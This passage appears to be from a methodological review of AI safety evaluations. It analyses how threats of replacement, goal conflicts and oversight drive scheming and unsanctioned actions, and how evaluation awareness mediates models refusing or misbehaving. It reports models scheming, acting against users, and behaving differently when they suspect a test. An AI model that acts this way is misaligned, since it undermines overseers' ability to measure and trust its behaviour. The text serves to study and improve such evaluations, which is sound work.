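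Some bias probably remains. The researchers more often sampled the settings they expected to cause trouble, so their revisions suited those settings better. For instance, half of all runs contained a threat of replacement, and only a quarter contained no threat. They think this bias had little effect on the comparison between factors, but they do not claim that tuned environments represent ordinary use.

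Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, took fewer precautions. They generated scenarios that gave the agent a long-term goal and a light hint to pursue it, ran four models, and kept 400 scenarios in which at least one model schemed. They then varied the goal, the hint, the pressure on the agent and the oversight, and tested five agents. An explicit goal had the strongest effect on scheming. That agrees with *Propensity Inference*, but the scenarios were selected for producing scheming when a goal and a hint were present, so removing either would tend to lower the rate. One criterion for scheming was also whether the agent's reasoning pursued a long-term goal beyond the user's task, and an agent is more likely to do that if it has been given such a goal. The effect may well be real, since it appeared in all five agents, but its size is uncertain.

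An evaluator can check for circularity by making a few irrelevant edits to the tuned scenario, in addition to the neutral control she would use in any paired test. If the unsafe rate falls as much when she changes the date as when she removes the threat, she can't attribute the fall to the threat's removal. Writing new scenarios after settling the list of factors is safer still, though many of these scenarios may produce no unsafe behaviour.

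### What makes models suspect a test

Tuned scenarios may also look artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues searched the available model reasoning for signs of this. Almost all clear suspicions of a test came from Claude models, mainly Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.5, 30 per cent of the runs they examined contained at least some suspicion. The rate was 69 per cent in one environment adapted from the simulations of Lynch and colleagues, but 6 per cent in one about buying computer chips.

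The researchers then fitted the same logistic regression to the suspicions of these three models. As expected, goal conflicts and threats made suspicion more likely, but they at most doubled the odds. Oversight and action efficacy had effects of similar size, although they had barely influenced unsanctioned behaviour. At least some models must therefore have processed those details, so it is less likely that efficacy had little effect on behaviour only because models failed to pick up the clues. Adding more filler had a modest effect on two of the three models, so a richer environment does not reliably make a test convincing.

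Suspicion did not consistently go with good behaviour. In one adapted environment, Opus 4.5 was suspicious in 69 per cent of the examined runs and took the unsanctioned action in 6 per cent of all its runs. Haiku 4.5 was suspicious in 96 per cent of the examined runs and took the action in 89 per cent of all its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues considered estimating the effect of suspicion on behaviour, but their data gave no strong evidence either way.

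### Effects on most models and effects on a few

The effects of goals come closest to holding across all models. The researchers fitted a separate logistic regression to each of the 253 combinations of model and environment. Where a goal instruction or a goal conflict had a clear effect, it increased unsanctioned behaviour 92 per cent of the time. Instructions in the system prompt also mostly had the expected effect. If a new model misbehaves more when its goal conflicts with its employer's, that alone does not distinguish it from other models.

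The effect of filler, by contrast, differed by developer. More irrelevant material increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's, made almost no difference to Google's and had mixed effects on OpenAI's. An average over all 23 models would have hidden these differences. An evaluator who shortens every scenario to save money could therefore change how the developers compare.

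The clearest trend with capability was that more capable models were more sensitive to goal conflict, but much of this trend comes from a few models in one environment. In the chip-buying scenario, a user asks an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase, and failing to send it counts as unsanctioned. The three Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but often asked the user for clarification first when there was one. Across all settings, Sonnet 4.5 failed to send it in 53 per cent of runs, while GPT-5 sent it in all 350 runs. Asking before sending a message that could upset a major decision may be sensible.

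The researchers repeated the analysis without this environment and three others in which the behaviour had a plausible innocent explanation. The effects of goal instructions and goal conflicts became much smaller for the more capable half of the models, and so did the share explained by strategic factors. The trend is therefore weak evidence that more capable models are becoming more willing to act against people.

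Absolute rates distinguish models more clearly, but only within a single environment. In the adapted scenario where Haiku 4.5 reached 89 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the unsanctioned action in 92 per cent of 5,081 runs and GPT-5 in none of 793. All the models faced the same random mix of settings, so this environment did not force every capable model to misbehave. In the environment where a model reviews transcripts for cheating, Llama 3.3 70B almost always recommended deployment despite the cheating. But many models in that environment had not read all the transcripts, so a high rate may reflect carelessness.

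The logistic model is not designed to find a model like D. When the researchers pooled several models, they gave each one its own intercept but assumed that every factor had the same effect on all of them. An evaluator would have to give D its own threat effect or fit it separately, as with the explanatory models of difficulty.

The fit also assumes that factors don't strengthen or weaken one another. Järviniemi and colleagues tested for a few such interactions involving action efficacy, found none significant and did not look further. They also list other limits. The study has only six distinct scenarios, because it was hard to build environments that could include all 12 factors. Many of the unsanctioned actions were mild compared with blackmail, and the results may not carry over to more serious ones. Above all, they measured how behaviour changes but did not test an explicit account of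 what the model believes about its situation or is trying to achieve.

An evaluator could learn more about D from a smaller design. She could write a dozen new scenarios, each in four versions that cover every combination of threat or no threat and goal conflict or no goal conflict, and run D and the reference pool on all of them. She would need to plan for extra runs to measure how much the conflict changes the threat's effect. If the runs are divided equally among the four versions, the estimate of that change has twice the standard error of the estimate of the threat's average effect, so making it equally precise takes about four times as many runs.

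## Measuring how much of an effect runs through evaluation awareness

The threat in item 4 raises D's unsafe rate by 50 points, and part of that effect may come from D suspecting that it is being tested. Causal mediation analysis separates the part of an effect that runs through a mediator, here evaluation awareness, from the rest.

### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose an evaluator gives a model the same harmful requests in two settings, one that looks like ordinary use and one that looks like a test.

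| Setting | Runs in which the model is aware | Refusal when unaware | Refusal when aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 60% | 80% |
| Test-like | 50% | 70% | 95% |

The model refuses 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 80 = 62 per cent of requests in the ordinary setting and 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 95 = 82.5 per cent in the test-like one. The total effect of the setting is the difference, 20.5 percentage points.

To split this effect, the evaluator calculates what would happen in one setting if awareness were as common as in the other:

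F(*s*, *t*) = (1 − *p*ₜ) × *R*(*s*, unaware) + *p*ₜ × *R*(*s*, aware)

Here *R* is a refusal rate from the table, *s* is the setting, and *p*ₜ is the share of aware runs in setting *t*.

The natural direct effect is the change in the refusal rate when the setting changes but awareness stays at its ordinary level. The rate would then be 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 95 = 72.5 per cent, so the direct effect is 72.5 − 62 = 10.5 points. The natural indirect effect is the change when the setting stays ordinary but awareness rises to its test-like level. The rate would then be 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 80 = 70 per cent, so the indirect effect is 70 − 62 = 8 points.

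The remaining 2 points come from an interaction. Awareness raises refusal by 25 points in the test-like setting but by only 20 in the ordinary one. The extra 5 points apply to the additional 40 per cent of runs in which the model is aware, which gives 0.4 × 5 = 2 points.

Some analysts count the interaction as part of the indirect effect. Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, measures the indirect effect in the changed setting, which gives 82.5 − 72.5 = 10 points here. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, also call this version the natural indirect effect, but explain that Judea Pearl used the name for the version that gives 8 points. Analysts using the same data could therefore report that awareness explains either 39 or 49 per cent of the total effect, depending on which version they use.

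A controlled direct effect is the effect of the setting when awareness is held at one value in every run. If the model were never aware, the setting would raise refusal by 70 − 60 = 10 points, and if it were always aware, by 95 − 80 = 15. The 10-point effect is what would remain if an evaluator made her tests completely convincing. The natural effects are more useful for explaining a gap she has already measured.

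### Common causes of awareness and refusal

The evaluator chooses the setting but not the runs in which the model suspects a test. The calculation is therefore valid only if no unmeasured factor makes the model more likely both to suspect a test and to refuse.

Suppose awareness has no effect on refusal, and half the requests are blatantly harmful while the rest are subtler. The model suspects a test in 50 per cent of runs with blatant requests and refuses 90 per cent of them. With the subtler requests, it suspects a test in 10 per cent of runs and refuses 50 per cent. It therefore refuses in 83 per cent of the runs where it suspects a test and 64 per cent of the others. The 19-point gap arises entirely because blatant requests make up a larger share of the runs where it suspects a test.

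Comparing aware and unaware runs of the same prompt removes this problem. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) does this with questions from FORTRESS, a benchmark of requests that threaten national security or public safety, using only questions that produced both kinds of run.

Within a run, a single thought can still cause both a mention of testing and a refusal. For example, a model might notice early in its reasoning that a request looks manipulative, which might lead it both to say that it could be in a test and to refuse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) found that recognising a test and recognising the type of scenario often occur together, sometimes in the same sentence. An analyst who labels such a sentence as awareness will also credit awareness with the effect of recognising the scenario.

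The test-like setting can also create a common cause of awareness and refusal. If its prompts state the harm more plainly than the ordinary ones do, that wording could raise both. Adjusting for the difference in wording would then remove part of the direct effect, while ignoring it would inflate the indirect effect. It is better to make the two versions differ as little as possible, as with any counterfactual edit.

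### Awareness that the model does not voice

The analysis also needs a valid measure of awareness. Researchers usually have another language model read the tested model's reasoning and flag any mention of a test. This detects only voiced awareness, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

In the example, suppose the model voices its awareness in only half of the aware runs, but behaves the same way in all of them. The evaluator would record awareness in 5 per cent of ordinary runs and 25 per cent of test-like runs. Her estimate of the indirect effect would fall from 8 points to about 4, and that of the direct effect would rise from 10.5 to about 17. The total effect would still be 20.5 points.

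*Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, by Montoya, Haskins and Adams, shows that a model can behave differently in contexts that look like tests even when its reasoning doesn't detectably mention a test. The researchers trained models to use type hints, which are annotations in Python code, more often in such contexts. They then resampled parts of the reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. There was still a gap in the use of type hints, of 7.0 per cent in one model and 65.3 per cent in a smaller one. Because the researchers had trained the models to behave this way, the figures show that the effect is possible but not how common it is.

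Another measure uses probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tested probes on six open-weight models. At its best layer, each model's probe separated benchmark prompts from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7, but a judge found no voiced awareness of being evaluated in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses.

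The probes and the judge also disagreed about which prompts made the models aware. The correlation between their scores was below 0.19 for every model, and for four of the six it was no higher than with a random direction in place of the probe. A mediation analysis could therefore give quite different answers depending on which measure it uses. Neither measure is clearly right, because the judge misses awareness that the model doesn't voice, and a probe may respond to the format of benchmark prompts, a problem that Heidari and colleagues also discuss.

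The measured rate of evaluation awareness also depends on the judge's instructions. On the original scale of 0 to 3, where the judge had to choose the lower category when unsure, roughly 3 to 6 per cent of responses from the trained OLMo 3 models showed some awareness. When Heidari and colleagues had the same responses scored from 0 to 100 with a new rubric, the share rose to between 57 and 67 per cent. An evaluator could check a sample by hand and report the indirect effect under more than one reasonable rubric.

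*Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness* (Aranguri) measures awareness by the probability that the model would write a sentence about being tested, whether or not it writes one in a particular run. According to Heidari and colleagues, this separates test prompts from ordinary ones with 10 to 100 times fewer runs, and the signal is present before the model starts reasoning. A probability can also distinguish a slight suspicion from a strong one, which a yes-or-no label can't. But it still depends on the model's tendency to put awareness into words.

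### When nearly every run is aware

The evaluator also needs both aware and unaware runs in each setting. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model voiced awareness of being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable. If a model considered in 96 of 100 runs that it might be in a test, four unaware runs would remain. If the true refusal rate in unaware runs were 70 per cent, an estimate from them would have a standard error of 23 percentage points.

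Running the test 1,000 times would reduce the standard error to about 7 points, but the 40 unaware runs might be unusual in other ways, for example because the model was distracted or misread the scenario. More runs would not fix this. The evaluator would need a version of the scenario that the model more often takes for real, or a measure that distinguishes suspicion that the scenario might be a test from near certainty that it is.

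Voiced awareness can also be too rare to provide much evidence of what awareness does. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds almost none in most of the open-weight models it tests on agentic misalignment scenarios.

When awareness changes only a little, though, the evaluator can put an upper bound on the indirect effect without knowing exactly how awareness affects behaviour. Threats at most doubled the odds of suspicion in the three Claude models that Järviniemi and colleagues examined. Suppose D suspects a test in 30 per cent of runs without the threat. Doubling the odds would raise that to 46 per cent. If the threat never makes D less suspicious, it changes D's suspicion in only 16 per cent of runs. At most 16 of the 50 points could then come from the change in suspicion, even if suspicion completely determined what D did in those runs.

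This limit holds even if awareness and behaviour have common causes. But suspicion must be measured accurately, since a threat that made D suspicious in another 30 per cent of runs, without D saying so, could have a much larger indirect effect.

### Components of a network as mediators

Mediation analysis is also a standard way to study the inside of a neural network. The mediator is then a component of the network, such as a neuron or an attention head (a component that moves information between words). Vig and colleagues used this method in 2020 to find the parts of language models responsible for gender bias.

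Suppose researchers want to know how changing "he" to "she" affects a model's answer to "The doctor called the nurse because he was late. Who was late?" They run the model on both versions and record one component's activity in each. Then they run the "he" version again, but replace that component's activity with its activity from the "she" version. Any change in the answer is the indirect effect through that component.

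The researchers can set the component to any value, so they don't have to assume that its natural variation is unconfounded. Evaluators who study awareness rarely have this control. They can insert a sentence into the model's reasoning, but the model may not treat it as its own conclusion, and the sentence may also convey something besides awareness.

A component's activity is exactly defined, but what it represents can be unclear. An effect through the component is an effect through evaluation awareness only if the activity represents awareness and nothing else that influences the behaviour.

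Components can also replace one another. In GPT-2, certain attention heads help the model complete a sentence with the right name, and backup heads take over when researchers disable the main ones. The usual method gave the main heads an indirect effect of 0.14 and the backups 0.74. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues stopped other components from compensating, the figures were 1.16 and 0.60. A small indirect effect may therefore mean that other components can compensate, and a small effect through evaluation awareness could have the same explanation. A model that refuses because it suspects a test might, without that suspicion, still refuse because it recognises the harm.

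### Conflicting evidence on voiced awareness

Studies disagree about whether voiced evaluation awareness changes what models do (Heidari and colleagues summarise several). In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) ran counterfactual tests in which reasoning about being evaluated reduced how often models acted covertly. Some of the improvement they measured after training against scheming may therefore have come from models recognising the tests.

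In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared unaltered runs of open-weight reasoning models, and also inserted text about evaluation into the models' reasoning. With both methods, they found only a limited effect on benchmark behaviour.

*Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (Aranguri and Bloom, May 2026), a study by the AI company Goodfire and UK AISI, found that evaluation awareness was correlated with safer behaviour across models. For one model, Kimi K2.5, it also found that awareness caused more refusals on FORTRESS. According to Bharadwaj and Kirk, models voiced awareness in about 3 to 6 per cent of runs in the study, and they refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those runs.

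Some of this disagreement may arise because the studies measure different quantities. If a model voices awareness in 6 per cent of runs and refuses 18 points more often in those runs, awareness raises its average refusal rate by 0.06 × 18 = 1.1 points. A large effect on aware runs would therefore be hard to see in the benchmark score. A study of refusal and a study of covert actions could also disagree and both be right, because a model that suspects a test may have more reason to hide an action than a refusal.

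*alignment evals*, an independent researcher's project, compared models' responses to prompts that the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had labelled as evaluation or deployment. Across six models from four developers, refusal rates were 7.5 to 13.0 points higher on the evaluation prompts, and the type of prompt predicted changes in refusal more reliably than voiced awareness did. Unvoiced awareness could explain these results, but so could differences in content, because the two sets of prompts were not versions of the same prompts.

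Counting the runs in which a model is aware of being tested doesn't measure how much that awareness changed its behaviour either. Anthropic reported that internal readouts connected test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company's report on the model gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed. The objection is fair, because a judge's opinion that awareness shaped a choice doesn't show what the model would have done without it, and the 43 per cent could include many trivial changes or many serious ones.

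### Two kinds of suspicion

The average effect of awareness may also depend on what the model thinks the test is for. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of the 55 harmful FORTRESS prompts that produced the most awareness. They separated runs in which the model thought the user was testing its capabilities, such as following complex instructions, from those in which it thought the user was testing its safety.

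| What the reasoning mentions | Share of runs | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| A test of capabilities | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| A test of safety | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test of neither kind | 4.0% | 77.2% |

The refusal rate is 8 percentage points higher in runs that mention a capability test than in runs that mention no test, and 45 points higher in runs that mention a safety test. A study that used one label for all kinds of awareness could find a large or a small effect depending on which kind its prompts produced. This may be another reason the earlier studies conflict.

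The rates in the table pool different prompts, so some of the gap may come from the prompts themselves. When Zhuang and Aranguri gave each prompt equal weight, refusal rates were 48.7 per cent with capability awareness and 73.6 per cent with safety awareness. This gap is still large, but smaller than the one in the pooled rates.

They tested for causation using runs that didn't mention a test. They replaced one sentence of the reasoning with a remark about testing and let the model continue 50 times. They tried 11 remarks on 52 prompts and compared each with the plain remark that the user was testing the model. The paper reports that ten of the 11 had the predicted effect. The largest contrast it highlights is 21.9 points, between a remark about following complex instructions and one about the ability to refuse.

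The paper contradicts itself about the direction of the effect. Its title and discussion associate remarks about capabilities with fewer refusals, but the text of the results describes them as reducing compliance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the kind of remark matters, but much weaker evidence of which kind leads to more refusals.

Removing awareness was harder than adding it. Zhuang and Aranguri cut the reasoning off just before a sentence about testing and let the model continue. In 66 per cent of the continuations, the model produced the same kind of awareness again, often in the next sentence. Comparing these runs with the originals would therefore understate the effect of awareness, because most of the runs meant to be unaware were still aware. Aranguri and Bloom had more success with Kimi K2.5, where the sentence itself seemed to drive the change in behaviour.

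### Why steering confuses the two paths

Researchers can also change a model's awareness by steering, which adds a pattern to the model's activations while it runs. Several studies have found that steering a model towards awareness also makes it refuse more. This could be because awareness causes refusal, or because the added pattern pushes the model towards refusal directly.

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tried to separate these paths in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They looked for neurons whose activity changes when the model's reasoning mentions being tested, and held those neurons at their average activity from the rest of the reasoning. The model then mentioned being tested much less often and refused fewer of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench.

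The drop in refusal was not mainly due to the loss of the awareness text. Feng and colleagues found that refusal still fell from 56.5 to 46.4 per cent on questions where the model never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention. Intervening on the same number of randomly chosen neurons left it at 54.5 per cent.

The researchers then repeated the intervention but kept the part of the neurons' output that lies along a direction associated with refusal. In a separate test on agent tasks, voiced awareness stayed low and some of the refusals came back. On SORRY-Bench, the researchers used the difference in results between the two interventions to estimate how much the neurons contribute directly to refusal.

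| Path from the neurons to refusal | Share of the fall in refusal |
|---|---|
| Awareness text in the reasoning | 4 to 10%, at most |
| Refusal component of the same neurons | 48 to 57% |
| Unvoiced awareness and other internal changes | 39 to 47% |

The intervals for the awareness text include zero. The last row gives an upper limit on the effect of unvoiced awareness, because it includes every other internal change that the intervention caused. If we treat the refusal component as a separate path, awareness of either kind explains at most about half of the fall.

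But the refusal component may not be entirely separate from evaluation awareness. Recognising a test might activate these neurons, which then make the model more likely to refuse. If so, part of the component's 48 to 57 per cent would belong to the indirect effect. Holding the neurons fixed can't show whether this happens, because it removes their contribution to refusal whatever activated them. Researchers could learn more by making the same request look more or less like a test and measuring whether the component changes with the model's awareness.

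The shares also come from one model and one set of requests, and they depend on how the researchers define the refusal direction. The refusal component accounted for 35 or 55 per cent, depending on the number of neurons, when the direction came from a single layer. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that steering removes awareness without changing anything else.

Steering can also change the kind of awareness a model shows. When Zhuang and Aranguri steered Qwen3-32B towards awareness, the share of aware runs that mentioned only a safety test fell from 43.9 to 19.4 per cent, while the share that mentioned only a capability test rose from 28.9 to 57.0 per cent. A measured change in refusal could therefore come from the kind of awareness as well as the amount.

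### Awareness across the OLMo 3 checkpoints

Researchers can use the published checkpoints of OLMo 3 to see when voiced awareness appears in training. After pretraining, the developers trained the model on example responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then on pairs of better and worse responses (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). Last came reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program or another fixed procedure can check.

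Feng and colleagues found similar rates of voiced awareness after SFT and DPO on two benchmarks of harmful requests, and a much higher rate after RLVR. The number of neurons that respond strongly to mentions of a test also grew. Bharadwaj and Kirk ran 444 prompts from five other safety benchmarks, eight times each, on checkpoints from every training stage. Voiced awareness was rare in pretraining, rose in SFT, fell sharply after DPO, and then grew by about half on average during RLVR.

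The studies disagree about DPO, perhaps because they used different prompts. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that DPO reduced awareness because its preferred responses mention tests less often than the SFT responses do (8 per cent against 21 per cent on prompts that appear in both datasets). A reader pointed out that DPO learns from the contrast between preferred and rejected responses, and only 1.6 per cent of the rejected ones mentioned a test. By that reasoning, DPO should have increased awareness, so the fall remains unexplained.

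The evidence about RLVR is stronger. OLMo 3.1 had the same training data as OLMo 3 but about three more weeks of RLVR, and it voiced evaluation awareness roughly twice as often. Feng and colleagues suggest that models may learn during RLVR to anticipate what evaluators will reward.

An increase in evaluation awareness may raise a safety score only slightly. If voiced awareness rose from 3 to 6 per cent of runs, and aware runs refused 18 percentage points more often, the average refusal rate would rise by only about half a point. RLVR might also change what the model does once it is aware. When Bharadwaj and Kirk compared aware and unaware runs of the same FORTRESS questions, the gap in refusal rates seemed to grow during RLVR, but it varied widely between checkpoints.

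Part of the increase may come from the model mentioning tests more often rather than recognising them better. Heidari and colleagues found that the base model already distinguished test prompts from ordinary prompts internally, and that this distinction became clearer with SFT and then changed little. Yet in the 32-billion-parameter model, voiced awareness rose from 3.8 per cent of responses after DPO to 6.1 per cent after the final stage. An evaluator who relied on the text alone could mistake this rise for an improvement in recognising tests.
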